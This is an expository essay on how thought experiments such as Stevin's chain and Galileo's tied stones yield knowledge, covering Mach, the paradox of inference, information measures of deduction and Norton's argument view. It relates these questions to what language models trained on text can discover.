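# Thought experiments, new conclusions, and what models trained on text can discover

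## What a thought experiment is and why its results are puzzling

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a particular situation and draws a conclusion from what would happen in it, without carrying it out. Galileo used thought experiments to argue about falling bodies, and Einstein used them to argue about light and gravity. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted had named the practice by about 1811, and later in the nineteenth century the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach made it a subject of study. One of Mach's favourite examples, already three hundred years old by then, is simple enough to work through in full.

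### Stevin's chain

Simon Stevin, a mathematician and engineer from Bruges, published the example in 1586 in a Dutch book on what he called the art of weighing. He wanted to know when two bodies balance if each rests on its own slope and a cord over the top joins them. A body obviously pulls harder on a steeper slope, but calculating how much harder is difficult. Pappus of Alexandria tried in antiquity and failed. Jordanus de Nemore found the right rule in the Middle Ages, but hardly anyone adopted it.

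In *Inclined plane*, Stevin imagines a triangle standing upright on a level base, with one side twice as long as the other. Around it he lays a wreath of fourteen equal spheres, evenly spaced on a string. Four lie on the long side, two lie on the short side, and eight hang underneath, four towards each end. To prove that the four balance the two, Stevin first supposes that the four outweigh the two. The hanging spheres add the same amount to both sides, so the wreath begins to slide. But once the spheres have moved along a few places, the wreath is arranged exactly as it was at the start, so it will keep sliding for ever, which Stevin calls absurd. The same reasoning rules out the two outweighing the four, so the wreath stays at rest. Removing the eight hanging spheres takes equal weight off both sides, and the four spheres on the long side still balance the two on the short side.

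The argument also works for sides that are not 2 to 1. If a uniform chain replaces the spheres, the sides are 4 and 3 units long, and each unit of chain weighs one unit, then a weight of 4 lies on the longer side and a weight of 3 on the shorter. The rest hangs below in a symmetrical curve that pulls equally on both corners. The loop cannot start to turn, so 4 still balances 3 without the hanging part. In general, two weights on slopes of the same height balance when they are in proportion to the lengths of the slopes. Modern mechanics gives the same result. If the two sides meet at a right angle, the triangle is 2.4 units high. The pull of a body along its slope is its weight times the height divided by the length, which is 4 × 2.4 / 4 = 2.4 on one side and 3 × 2.4 / 3 = 2.4 on the other.

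The absurd result that Stevin excludes is a loop that starts moving spontaneously, by its own weight. A loop that somebody had pushed would go round forever on a perfectly smooth triangle, and there is nothing absurd about that. Van Dyck draws this distinction in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin's Mechanics* and notes that commentators have too often overlooked it.

Stevin got this result without weighing anything. He could not have built the apparatus, because every real slope has friction, which might hold a real loop of chain still even if the law were false. Yet he arrived at a numerical law of statics, which he then applied to pulleys, ships on slipways and wagons on hills. The central question of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) is how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking. If learning something new about the world takes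 new information, there is also the question of where that information came from.

### Mach's answer

Mach, in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), traced Stevin's conclusion to experience Stevin had gathered long before. He argued that everything people observe leaves an imprint on them, though they never analyse most of it and put only a small part into words. Mach called this store of experience instinctive knowledge. He thought it was mainly negative, meaning that people can tell what cannot happen much better than what must, because the impossible case clashes with everything they have seen. Nobody has ever seen a heavy loop start turning by itself, so Stevin's readers sense that this is impossible as soon as he describes one.

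This also explains why the chain persuades people who would have doubted a table of measurements. Friction spoils measurements, and an experimenter can be wrong about which conditions matter. Instinctive knowledge seems free of such faults because nobody remembers having contributed anything to it. But Mach thought it could be wrong. When a current runs through a wire just above a compass needle and parallel to it, everything looks symmetrical, so instinct suggests that the needle has no reason to turn one way rather than the other. Yet it always turns to a definite side. Mach concluded that instinct has value only in areas that people know very well.

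Mach also explained why Stevin seems to get out more than he put in. The chain stays at rest because a body can sink only if an equal weight rises equally high, or double the weight half as high, and so on. With sides of 4 and 3, if the chain slipped by one unit of length, the weight of 4 would sink by 0.6 and the weight of 3 would rise by 0.8, and weight times height is 2.4 in both cases. Stevin knew this general rule from pulleys but did not dare to assert it for slopes without further support. Mach argued that if the rule did not hold everywhere, people could never have had the experiences that make a self-turning chain seem absurd.

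That account explains where the confidence comes from better than it explains why anyone is entitled to it. No one has experience of frictionless loops. People have seen wheels run down and dropped stones stay where they land, and applying that experience to Stevin's triangle extends it to a case they have never met. Mach offers no rule for when that step is safe beyond familiarity with the field, and the compass needle shows that feeling certain is not a reliable test. A vague sense that something never happens also cannot produce the ratio of 4 to 3 by itself. To get the ratio, Stevin had to notice the symmetry of the hanging part, count spheres against lengths and subtract equals from equals. Calling his starting point instinctive does not explain what kind of reasoning that was.

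Scholars also disagree about whether the starting point comes from experience at all. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, guessed that Stevin, if pressed, would have appealed to the idea of gravity itself, as a force that tends to bring bodies into equilibrium. Van Dyck reads Stevin similarly. For Stevin, every heavy body has a centre of gravity and a position in which it comes to rest, so a wreath that kept itself turning would be unlike any heavy body. On this reading the premise belongs to Stevin's concept of weight, which raises the question of how he acquired that concept. Gooding (1998), in *Thought experiments*, describes the general dispute. Rationalists hold that thought can apprehend laws of nature directly, while empiricists reply that thought experiments rely on hidden empirical information. Mach is plainly an empiricist, but an empiricist still has to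 show where that information enters the reasoning.

### Real experiments, simulations and illustrations

Most thought experiments follow the same steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example from the Roman poet Lucretius. We imagine a situation, let it run or change something in it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion. Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge must have stopped it, and that thing is itself in space. He concluded that space is infinite. This does not follow, because a space can be finite without having an edge, as the circumference of a circle is. Thought experiments can therefore fail, in this case because of an assumption that Lucretius had no reason to notice.

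In a real experiment, something outside the experimenter's head can also go against expectation. Buzzoni (2025), in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge*, finds real and thought experiments alike in nearly every other respect. In both, experimenters use a particular set-up to ask a question about nature, and they vary the circumstances to answer it. But only in a real experiment do the experimenter's body and apparatus act on the thing under study and undergo its effects. In Buzzoni's example, someone puts two coins into an empty money box, then two more, and the box falls into a deep lake. An onlooker knows that it holds four coins without sending a diver to check. But if the person with the coins was a conjurer, the onlooker has reason to doubt this, and thinking harder about the box will not remove the doubt. Mach had already observed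 that the less definite the outcome of a thought experiment, the greater the need for a physical one.

Computer simulations fall somewhere between thought experiments and real experiments. A person chooses a model and its starting values, and then a machine physically carries out the steps, outside the person's control. The result may surprise everyone. Some philosophers therefore call simulations opaque and thought experiments transparent, since in a thought experiment the thinker follows each step. Buzzoni answers that this is a difference of degree, and that a very simple simulation can be more transparent than a difficult thought experiment. He seems right. But simulating a hurricane involves no contact with a real one, so if objects appear in the simulation that don't seem to belong there, only a real test can reliably settle whether they occur in real hurricanes.

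Illustrations are harder to separate because they often look the same on the page. Isaac Newton described a cannon that fires a ball further and further, until the earth curves away as fast as the ball falls and it returns to where it started. The moon stays in orbit the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the cannon as a thought experiment, but one that makes an established result vivid, since calculation leads to the same conclusion. Without the cannon, Newton's readers would have understood less but had the same evidence, whereas Stevin's wreath was his book's only proof of the law. The puzzle about new knowledge concerns cases like Stevin's, where the conclusion depends on the imagined situation.

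### Deduction, induction and abduction

Describing what Stevin did with his premises requires a few terms from logic. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if the library closes at six on Sundays and today is Sunday, it closes at six today. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to further cases, as when a commuter whose train has been late every Monday since spring expects it to be late next Monday. Abduction proposes a hypothesis because it would explain something surprising, as when someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor and supposes that the washing machine has leaked.

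The commuter and the owner of the washing machine may both be wrong even though all their premises are true. Philosophers call such inferences ampliative, because the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Deduction avoids that risk, but on the usual view its conclusion adds nothing to the premises.

Stevin's proof contains both sorts, at least if Mach is right. If the loop does not start moving by itself, the hanging part pulls equally on both sides, and friction plays no role, then the ratio follows by deduction. According to Mach, the first premise rests on a very broad induction from everyday life. If so, the law is only as trustworthy as that induction, even if the geometry is rigorous. Yet people had lived with the same everyday experience for thousands of years, and very few had arrived at the law.

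### How a language model is made and used

A language model raises a similar question about where new conclusions could come from. It is a computer program built around a large network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training software then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network continues text well, and it has learned many facts and methods of calculation because they help with prediction. In a second stage of training, the model produces many answers to a question, people or other programs grade them, and the software adjusts the numbers to favor the kind of answer that earned high grades. In mathematics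 and programming, the grade can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct, so this stage can reinforce a solution that appears in no document.

The numbers in a finished model normally stay fixed when someone uses it. The model produces its output one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Many models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, in which they can try one approach, run into a contradiction and start on another. Developers also connect models to tools. A search engine supplies text that was not in the training collection, and running code returns the results of calculations. A proof checker catches mistakes by accepting a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, but it supplies no observations of the world.

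Without a search engine or an instrument, such a model has to work with what it already has, as Stevin did at his desk. Do thought experiments ever yield conclusions that go beyond their premises, or do they only bring out what the premises already implied? And does the answer matter for what a model can discover when it starts almost entirely from text that people have already written?

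## What it means for a conclusion to be contained in its premises

Stevin's law followed from his premises, yet almost nobody who shared those premises had known the law. To tell whether a thought experiment goes beyond its premises, we first need to define "beyond". Logicians have long argued about this, mostly using simpler examples than Stevin's. Anyone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man must accept that Socrates is mortal. But then they seem to have accepted it already, and it is hard to see what the reasoning was for.

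### The paradox of inference

In a 1934 logic textbook, the American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel turned this worry into a dilemma that philosophers call the paradox of inference. An inference is valid when its premises guarantee its conclusion. Cohen and Nagel argued that premises cannot guarantee a conclusion they do not contain, and that a conclusion that only repeats its premises is not worth drawing. In their words, "the conclusion cannot be contained in the premises and also possess novelty" (quoted in D'Agostino 2014, *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*). It would follow that no inference is both valid and useful. But mathematicians make discoveries by valid inference, so something in the dilemma must be wrong.

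John Stuart Mill had made much the same complaint in 1843 about the syllogism, the three-line form of argument in the Socrates example. His example was the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive. Mill argued that anyone who says all men are mortal has already said that the duke is mortal, and can't be sure of the general statement while the duke's case is in doubt. Archbishop Whately, a leading logician of the day, had replied that reasoning brings out what the premises already contain. Mill asked how a few definitions and axioms could contain a whole science like geometry.

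Mill's own answer was that the new knowledge comes earlier, when people infer from the deaths of John, Thomas and many others that everyone else will die too. The general sentence records that inference, and applying it to the duke is like reading back one's own notes. People can even reason from one case to the next without a general rule. Mill tells of a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer to teach his workmen how to make fine colours. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful and could not convert the handfuls into weights, because he had never formed a rule. The dyer's skill is close to what Mach later called instinctive knowledge.

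Mill's answer works better for the duke than for geometry. Even if Euclid's axioms are notes about lines and circles that people have seen, the theorems are not easy to read off them. And some general premises are not records of cases. If a library announces that every book borrowed in December is due on 5 January, a reader who borrows one on 12 December can deduce the due date without a librarian having examined that loan first.

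The German logician Gottlob Frege kept the word "contained" in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884) but changed the picture behind it. He wanted to show that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions alone, and he also thought it extends our knowledge. He wrote that the consequences are contained in the definitions as plants are in their seeds, not as beams are in a house. If so, a reader can't find the consequences just by inspecting the definitions, the way a visitor can find the beams by walking through the house.

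Frege supported this with a proof of his own, which Macbeth (2012) examines in *Diagrammatic reasoning in Frege's Begriffsschrift*. In 1879 Frege derived a theorem about sequences from four definitions. Applied to families, the theorem implies that if two different women both belong to your maternal line, one of them belongs to the other's. This depends on each person having only one mother. It fails with "parent" instead of "mother", since your two grandmothers are both your ancestors and usually neither descends from the other. Under Frege's key definition, of what it is to come later in such a sequence, a woman belongs to your maternal line if she has every property that your mother has and that always passes from a person to that person's mother. Few people who read that definition will see the theorem in it. Macbeth reports that Frege regarded such a proof as ampliative, but not in the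 usual sense of the word, because the theorem cannot be false if the definitions hold.

According to Nuñez Hernández's *Deducción y conocimiento nuevo* (2024), Cohen and Nagel held that deduction offers only psychological novelty, the surprise that people feel at some conclusions. The philosopher Carl Hempel similarly wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras' theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry. Michael Dummett objected that mathematics would then be merely a matter of getting things down on paper, which he called nonsense.

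Nuñez Hernández thinks the paradox depends on an ambiguity. Implication is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone notices it, while reasoning is something people do, and they may do it slowly, badly or not at all. If "contained" means "implied", the premises can contain a conclusion that someone who accepts them has never thought of. I think this removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show what the person gains by reaching the conclusion, or whether they gain anything more than surprise.

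### Counting cases

In the early 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap gave "contained" an exact meaning. They built on Karl Popper's idea that a statement is informative to the extent that it rules things out. For example, three yes-or-no facts, such as whether Anna is at home, whether Ben is at home, and whether their car is in the drive, allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. "Anna or Ben is at home" rules out the two cases in which both are out, one with the car there and one without it. "Anna is not at home" rules out the four cases in which she is in. In the two remaining cases Anna is out and Ben is in, and they differ only in whether the car is there.

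These premises imply that Ben is at home. On its own, that conclusion excludes the four cases in which Ben is out. But the premises already exclude both the two in which Anna is also out and the two in which she is in. If all eight cases are equally likely, each halving of their number counts as one bit of information. The premises cut eight cases to two, so they carry two bits. Adding the conclusion leaves the same two cases, so it adds no information.

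The same holds for every valid deduction, however long. People invoke a related limit when they argue about what a model can get from its training text. The measure also assigns the most information to a contradiction, because a contradiction excludes every case. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this odd result and remarked that such a sentence is too informative to be true.

With three facts, anyone can write out the eight possible cases and check whether the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation one could always recognise a logical truth by inspecting it, and a complete table of cases is such a notation. But the table doubles with each added fact. For 100 facts it has 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of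 the universe.

Nobody needs the whole table to see that Ben is at home, and good programs find shortcuts through many puzzles with far more than 100 facts, but no known shortcut always works. A method counts as fast if the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for all such problems would give a fast method for a huge family of other hard problems too. Most computer scientists believe that there is none. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that a central version of the problem, called 3-SAT, does not need exponential time, but whether a fast method exists is still an open question. So the case count can put the gain from a conclusion at zero even when nobody has a practical way of finding out whether it follows.

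### Surface and depth information

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, echoing the philosopher C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy. In *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970), Hintikka counted possibilities as they look to someone who has not yet done the reasoning.

Suppose someone reports that at a party of five, every guest shook hands with exactly three of the others. The report sounds possible but can't be true. Each handshake adds two to the sum of the guests' totals, so the sum must be even, and five times three is fifteen. Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, calls such possibilities merely apparent, and says that only logical inference entitles anyone to disregard them. Depth information excludes them from the start, as Bar-Hillel and Carnap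 did, so deduction never increases it. Surface information counts them until someone shows that they are impossible, so it grows as the reasoning goes on.

Hintikka traced the growth in information to steps that bring another individual into the argument. From "every person has a mother" it follows that every person has a maternal grandmother. The premise relates two people, but the proof needs a third, whom the reasoner gets by applying the premise to the mother. Hintikka was concerned with logic that uses words such as "every" and "some", for which no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. He doubted that a measure of information was useful if people could not always work out, even in principle, how much information they had.

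D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, object that Hintikka's remedy applies only to some inferences about relations. For yes-or-no facts, surface and depth information are the same, so solving even a very hard puzzle with 100 facts counts as yielding nothing new. This is strange, because the easy step to the grandmother does count as a gain. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) find further conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's account and extend D'Agostino's alternative to inferences with "every" and "some".

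### Reasoners with limited means

That alternative starts from the information a person holds, meaning what she can work out in practice and not just in principle. D'Agostino and Floridi ask whether a reasoner has to suppose something that the premises do not give her. She can conclude that Ben is at home without supposing anything, because she knows that Anna or Ben is at home and that Anna is not. They put such inferences at depth 0 and call them truly uninformative.

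Now say she knows that Anna or Ben is at home, but not which. She also knows that if Anna is at home the cat has eaten, and that if Ben is at home the cat has eaten. She supposes that Anna is at home, and finds that the cat has eaten. Then she supposes that Anna is not, which means that Ben is, and again the cat has eaten. She drops both suppositions and concludes that the cat has eaten. D'Agostino and Floridi call what she supposed virtual information, and they place the inference at depth 1. A supposition inside a supposition takes her to depth 2, and so on.

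They compare this to moving triangles. Two scalene triangles that are mirror images have equal sides and angles, but you cannot slide one onto the other within the plane. One has to leave the plane, turn over and come back. For a creature that knew only two dimensions, this would mean moving through a third dimension that it had never encountered in its world.

The number of steps needed to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises at depth *k* grows no faster than *n* to the power 2*k* + 2, where *n* is the total number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. With 100 symbols, that is of the order of ten thousand steps at depth 0, a hundred million at depth 1 and 10^24 at depth 5. Computer scientists therefore count every fixed depth as manageable, though an actual computer could not always finish the check. With no limit on depth, the method gives all of ordinary logic for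 yes-or-no facts. D'Agostino concludes that the information gained from suppositions is objectively new, not just psychologically new.

The depth of Stevin's proof depends on what counts as given. He supposed that the four spheres outweigh the two, concluded that the wreath would turn for ever, and so rejected the supposition. If the premises already include "if the four outweigh the two, the wreath turns", he needs only that and "the wreath does not turn" to conclude that the four do not outweigh the two, and the inference has depth 0. If he has to work out the conditional himself, he needs the supposition.

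D'Agostino and Floridi admit two limits. Hardness is a property of infinite classes of problems, not of single inferences, and the claim that ordinary logic is hard in this sense rests on an unproved conjecture. One of their own examples raises a third difficulty. In it, a conclusion follows from seven premises in eleven steps without any suppositions, so by their standard it is uninformative, though hardly anyone would see it at a glance. Yet "Anna is at home or she is not" does require virtual information, because a reasoner who starts with no premises can reach it only by supposing each half in turn. Depth measures one kind of difficulty, but people can also learn something new from a long chain of easy steps.

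### Three senses of "new"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" in different senses. A conclusion is new to the thinker if they had not believed or noticed it before. It is new beyond the premises if nobody could deduce it from them. It is conceptually new if the concepts in the premises cannot express it.

The result of a long multiplication is new only in the sense that the thinker didn't know it. Hardly anyone knows offhand that 7,283 × 4,691 is 34,164,553, but the rules of arithmetic settle it. The logician Marie Duží would still distinguish the multiplication from its answer. *The Paradox of Inference and the Non-Triviality of Analytic Information*, from The Informational Turn, reports her view that truths of this kind give no information about the state of the world but do convey a way of arriving at them.

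A theorem proved from known axioms is also contained in its premises, even when it is new to everyone alive. The proof may use a new definition, as Frege's did. Finding that definition is an achievement, but a writer could replace the defined word with its definition throughout, so the old concepts could already express the theorem.

A forecast can go beyond its premises without using any new concepts. Suppose a hydrologist uses rainfall figures and records of past floods to predict that a river will reach 4.2 metres on Thursday. The concepts of river, metre and Thursday are already familiar, but the premises don't contain the forecast, because the same records are also compatible with a level of 3.9 metres.

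In one of Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, the second generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. To explain such ratios, Mendel proposed in 1866 that each plant carries a pair of hereditary factors for a trait, one from each parent, and that a factor can be present without showing. Biologists later called these factors genes. The counts described only visible shapes, so Mendel's conclusion introduced a new concept, and the counts did not imply it. A conclusion that introduces a new concept usually goes beyond its premises in this way. The exceptions are trivial, as when someone deduces "Anna is at home or peas have genes" from "Anna is at home."

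The boundary can be hard to draw, as with the electromagnetic field. Earlier physics dealt with bodies and the forces between them, whereas a field has a strength even where there is no body. One could try to define that strength in the old terms, as the force a small charged body would feel at that point. But in James Clerk Maxwell's theory the field also stores energy and carries waves through empty space, which this definition does not cover.

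### The price of going beyond the premises

With Anna out and Ben in, two cases were left, one with the car in the drive and one without. Suppose a neighbour concludes that the car is there, because Anna usually takes the bus. This leaves one case, so the neighbour gains one bit of information that they could not have deduced from the two premises. But the premises also allow the excluded case, which may be the real one. Every ampliative inference goes beyond its premises by excluding a case they leave open, so it is always possible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false.

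Philosophers have long asked what justifies taking that risk. Swartz (1993), in *Getting from P to Q*, dates the best-known form of the question to David Hume in 1739. Hume pointed out that past experience supports a prediction only if the future will resemble the past, and that appealing to past experience to establish this is circular. In 1955 Nelson Goodman added a further problem. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for the remaining emeralds, so the examined cases alone do not settle which rule to extend.

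Adding a premise can also hide the risk. If the neighbour adds "whenever Anna is out and Ben is in, the car is in the drive", the conclusion about the car follows by deduction and no longer goes beyond the premises. But the neighbour has no more evidence than before, so the doubt about the step becomes doubt about the added premise. Counting cases gives no reason to prefer one way of writing down this reasoning over the other.

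Stevin's chain allows the same choice, since "no heavy loop starts turning by itself" can count as one of his premises or as a step beyond them. Either way, his readers need a reason to believe that a frictionless loop would stay at rest. People who agree about what follows from what can still disagree about whether imagining the loop gives them that reason.

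## The view that a thought experiment is an argument

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since 1986 that imagining the loop does not by itself give anyone such a reason. In his view, known as the argument view, a thought experiment is an argument in the form of a story, and it supports its conclusion only as far as the argument does. Norton first developed the view using examples from Einstein, but much of the debate about it has concerned Galileo's falling bodies.

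### Galileo's tied stones

Galileo wrote *Two New Sciences* (1638) as a conversation between Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, and Sagredo, an intelligent amateur. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reprints the exchange on falling bodies in English. Aristotle had taught that bodies of different weights fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights. Salviati doubts that Aristotle ever tested this. Sagredo says he has, and that a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more, dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres), lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati then offers to prove, without any experiment, that a heavier body does not fall faster than a lighter one of the same material.

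In Galileo's dialogue, Salviati gets Simplicio to agree that every falling body has a definite speed fixed by nature, which only force or resistance can change. Simplicio also agrees that joining a faster body to a slower one slows the faster and speeds up the slower. If a large stone falls with a speed of 8 and a small one with a speed of 4, the two tied together must then fall more slowly than 8. But together they are heavier than the large stone alone, so by Simplicio's rule that heavier bodies fall faster, they must fall faster than 8. If speed is strictly proportional to weight, the small stone weighs half as much as the large one, and the pair should fall at 12.

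Simplicio is "all at sea" and objects that the small stone must add its weight to the large one. Salviati replies that it does on a balance but not during a fall. Hemp laid on a stone in a balance adds its few ounces, but hemp that falls with the stone does not press on it, just as you cannot strike a man with a lance if he runs away as fast as you chase him. Salviati concludes that large and small bodies fall at the same speed if they have the same specific gravity, or weight for their volume. Simplicio still finds this hard to believe of bird-shot and a cannon ball. Salviati admits that the larger ball may land two finger-breadths ahead, but says this small gap does not excuse Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits.

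The hemp causes some trouble for the proof. The contradiction requires the pair to be heavier than the large stone, but Salviati then says that the small stone adds no weight while both are falling. An Aristotelian could answer that the pair is therefore not heavier in the relevant sense, so the rule never predicted a speed above 8. Galileo's best reply is probably that Aristotle meant the weight a balance shows, since that is what people mean when they call something a hundred-pound ball.

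### What the tied stones prove

Written out with its tacit premises, Salviati's proof needs six assumptions:

1. If two bodies of the same material differ only in weight, the heavier one falls faster. (The rule under attack, in a weaker form than Aristotle's.)
2. Each falling body has one speed, fixed by nature. (Stated.)
3. A faster body and a slower one, once joined, fall together at a speed between the two. (Stated.)
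4. The rule in 1 applies to two stones tied together just as it applies to a single stone. (Tacit.)
5. The tied stones weigh more than the large stone alone. (Stated.)
6. The tied stones differ from the large stone in nothing else that affects how fast they fall, such as shape. (Tacit.)

Assumption 3 implies that the pair falls more slowly than the large stone, while assumptions 1, 4, 5 and 6 together imply that it falls faster. Under assumption 2 the pair has only one speed, so the six assumptions cannot all be true. This is a deduction, and its result was new to Simplicio even though he had accepted the assumptions or had not objected to them.

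Deduction does not settle which of the six to give up. Galileo gives up the rule that heavier bodies fall faster. Rejecting that rule is not enough to show that all stones fall at the same speed, because speed could still depend on weight in some other way. To show it, we can add the premise that the speed of a falling stone depends only on its weight. Twelve one-pound stones then all fall at the same speed. If we tie them together, none of them slows down or speeds up the others, so the bundle keeps that speed. Every other twelve-pound stone must fall at the same speed as the bundle, because it weighs the same. The same reasoning works for any two weights in a ratio of whole numbers, and for all weights if speed changes smoothly with weight.

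Equal fall follows deductively from that premise. But nothing in the story of the two stones supports the premise, and it is false in air, where, as Salviati himself mentions, gold beaten into a thin leaf floats. Someone who wants Galileo's positive conclusion can either jump to it or add a premise that is about as bold. The neighbour who guessed that Anna's car was in the drive had the same choice. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, takes the jump to be a direct perception of a law of nature.

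The restriction to one material also matters. Suppose someone holds that denser bodies fall faster, so that a lump of lead falls at 8 and a lump of cork at 4. Tied together, they have an average density between the two, and the rule gives them a speed between 8 and 4 without contradiction, so tying the bodies together cannot refute it. Galileo needed observations for lead and cork. Salviati says that a marble egg sinks in water a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg, but in air, over a drop of twenty cubits, it lands less than four finger-breadths ahead. The difference shrinks as the medium gets thinner. Later in the dialogue he extrapolates from water and air to a vacuum, which he had never observed, and infers that the difference would vanish there.

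### Ways out of the contradiction

Tamar Szabó Gendler, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), grants that Galileo's opponents had logical escapes. One is to deny assumption 4. An Aristotelian could say that two tied stones are still two bodies, which hinder each other, while a single stone of the same total weight is one body and falls faster. The rule and the in-between speed then concern different things and do not conflict. But this makes the speed of the stones depend on how firmly they are tied. Gendler thinks that people who picture the stones are right to reject this, and that imagining the case therefore justifies more than a plain argument from the same information would.

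This escape may be more reasonable than it sounds. *Two Ways of Imagining Galileo's Experiment* (2021) points out that the usual reading attributes to Aristotelians an extremely liberal idea of what counts as a body, and argues that they need not have held it. A sensible Aristotelian would not have thought that two stones become a new body, with its own natural speed, whenever someone ties them together with string.

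In a thick liquid the escape is true. Suppose two steel balls sink in a deep tank of honey, and one has twice the diameter of the other and so eight times the weight. Each soon reaches a steady speed, at which the friction balances its weight. At a given speed the friction on a small ball in honey is proportional to its diameter, so the large ball has eight times the weight but only twice the friction, and it falls at speed 4 if the small ball falls at speed 1. If a long thread joins the balls, the total weight is 9 and the total friction is 2 + 1 = 3 for each unit of speed, so the pair falls at 3, slower than the large ball and faster than the small one, as Simplicio agreed it should. A single ball made by melting the two together also weighs 9, but its diameter is only 2.08 times that of the small ball, so it falls at about 4.3, faster than the large ball. Assumption 6 fails here because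 the speed depends on shape as well as weight.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg made this kind of objection in 2004. They pointed out that in some real situations speeds of fall are proportional to weight, much as Aristotle said. Balls of equal size falling through honey are an example, if one counts their weight in the liquid. Even in a vacuum, they noted, bodies near the earth do not all fall at exactly the same rate. Gravity is slightly weaker higher up, so a tall body and a squat one fall at slightly different rates. They call assumption 3 the principle that speed is mediative. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020) builds a formal proof on that principle, and another on a principle that Galileo never formulates. Both proofs, like the informal argument, are only as good as their premises, which somebody has to supply.

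These cases count heavily against the idea that Galileo proved his law by thought alone. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, remarks that if Galileo had succeeded, he would have proved a law about the physical world independently of experience. But the conclusion does not hold in honey, which is part of the physical world. We need observation to tell whether a stone falling in air behaves more like a stone in a vacuum or a ball in honey.

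### Norton's claim

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton starts by assuming that pure thought cannot produce knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know. For the result to count as knowledge, the transformation must preserve truth, as deduction does, or make truth likely, as good induction does. Norton knows no way to do this except by argument.

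Norton claims that any thought experiment can be rebuilt as an argument from stated or tacit premises, and that belief in its outcome is justified only as far as that argument justifies it. He also claims that people who conduct a thought experiment are carrying out an argument in their heads, perhaps in shortened form and with some premises left out. This second claim is riskier because it is partly psychological. Norton admits that a prudent person might assert only the claim about justification and wait for psychologists to settle the other.

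For Norton, an argument may be deductive, inductive or informal, and it may include premises from outside any theory. A thought experiment differs from other arguments in that it describes an imaginary situation and includes details that do not matter to the general conclusion. Salviati, for example, could have used a brick and a pebble instead of stones. In principle, one can therefore remove the stones and still prove the same thing, although the argument may be harder to follow.

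Experience enters a thought experiment through its premises. When people imagine a traveller at the edge of the universe, for instance, they rely on knowing that they have never met a boundary in space with nothing behind it. Mach left open what kind of reasoning turns instinctive knowledge into a law. On this account, the knowledge supplies premises and the reasoning is ordinary argument.

Norton supports the claim about justification by rebuilding many thought experiments from physics as arguments. These include some that other philosophers had offered as counterexamples, and he has found no exceptions. He supports the claim about psychology with an analogy. If a clairvoyant's statements about your life exactly matched what is in your school yearbook, you would suspect that the clairvoyant had read it. Likewise, if thought experiments never deliver more than arguments can, the simplest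 explanation is that they are arguments.

Galileo's passage on falling bodies fits Norton's view that a thought experiment is an argument. Salviati asks for agreement to one premise after another and then draws the consequence. Norton (1996) notes in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* that Galileo calls the passage a *dimonstrazione*, which one English translation renders as "demonstration" and another as "argument". The objections that avoid Galileo's conclusion also fit Norton's view, because each denies a premise. His own example is a heavy gold nugget that trails a parachute of thin gold leaf. The two together fall at an intermediate speed, and there is no contradiction because the pair differs in shape from a nugget of the same total weight.

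Gendler objected that someone who has only the bare argument can avoid the conclusion, while someone who pictures the stones will not. *Parts of Falling Objects* suggests that the bare argument can be made much tighter than she allows, and Picha (2011) argues this directly in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*. He claims that Gendler's reconstruction is too simple, and that a fuller version, which mentions no particular stones, justifies its conclusion just as strongly as Galileo's thought experiment does. If Picha is right, picturing the stones makes the premises easier to accept but gives no further reason to accept them.

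### Thought experiments that go wrong

Two thought experiments can support contrary results. Norton collects such pairs and says that any theory of thought experiments should explain what went wrong in the bad one, and that it isn't enough to know from elsewhere that its result is false.

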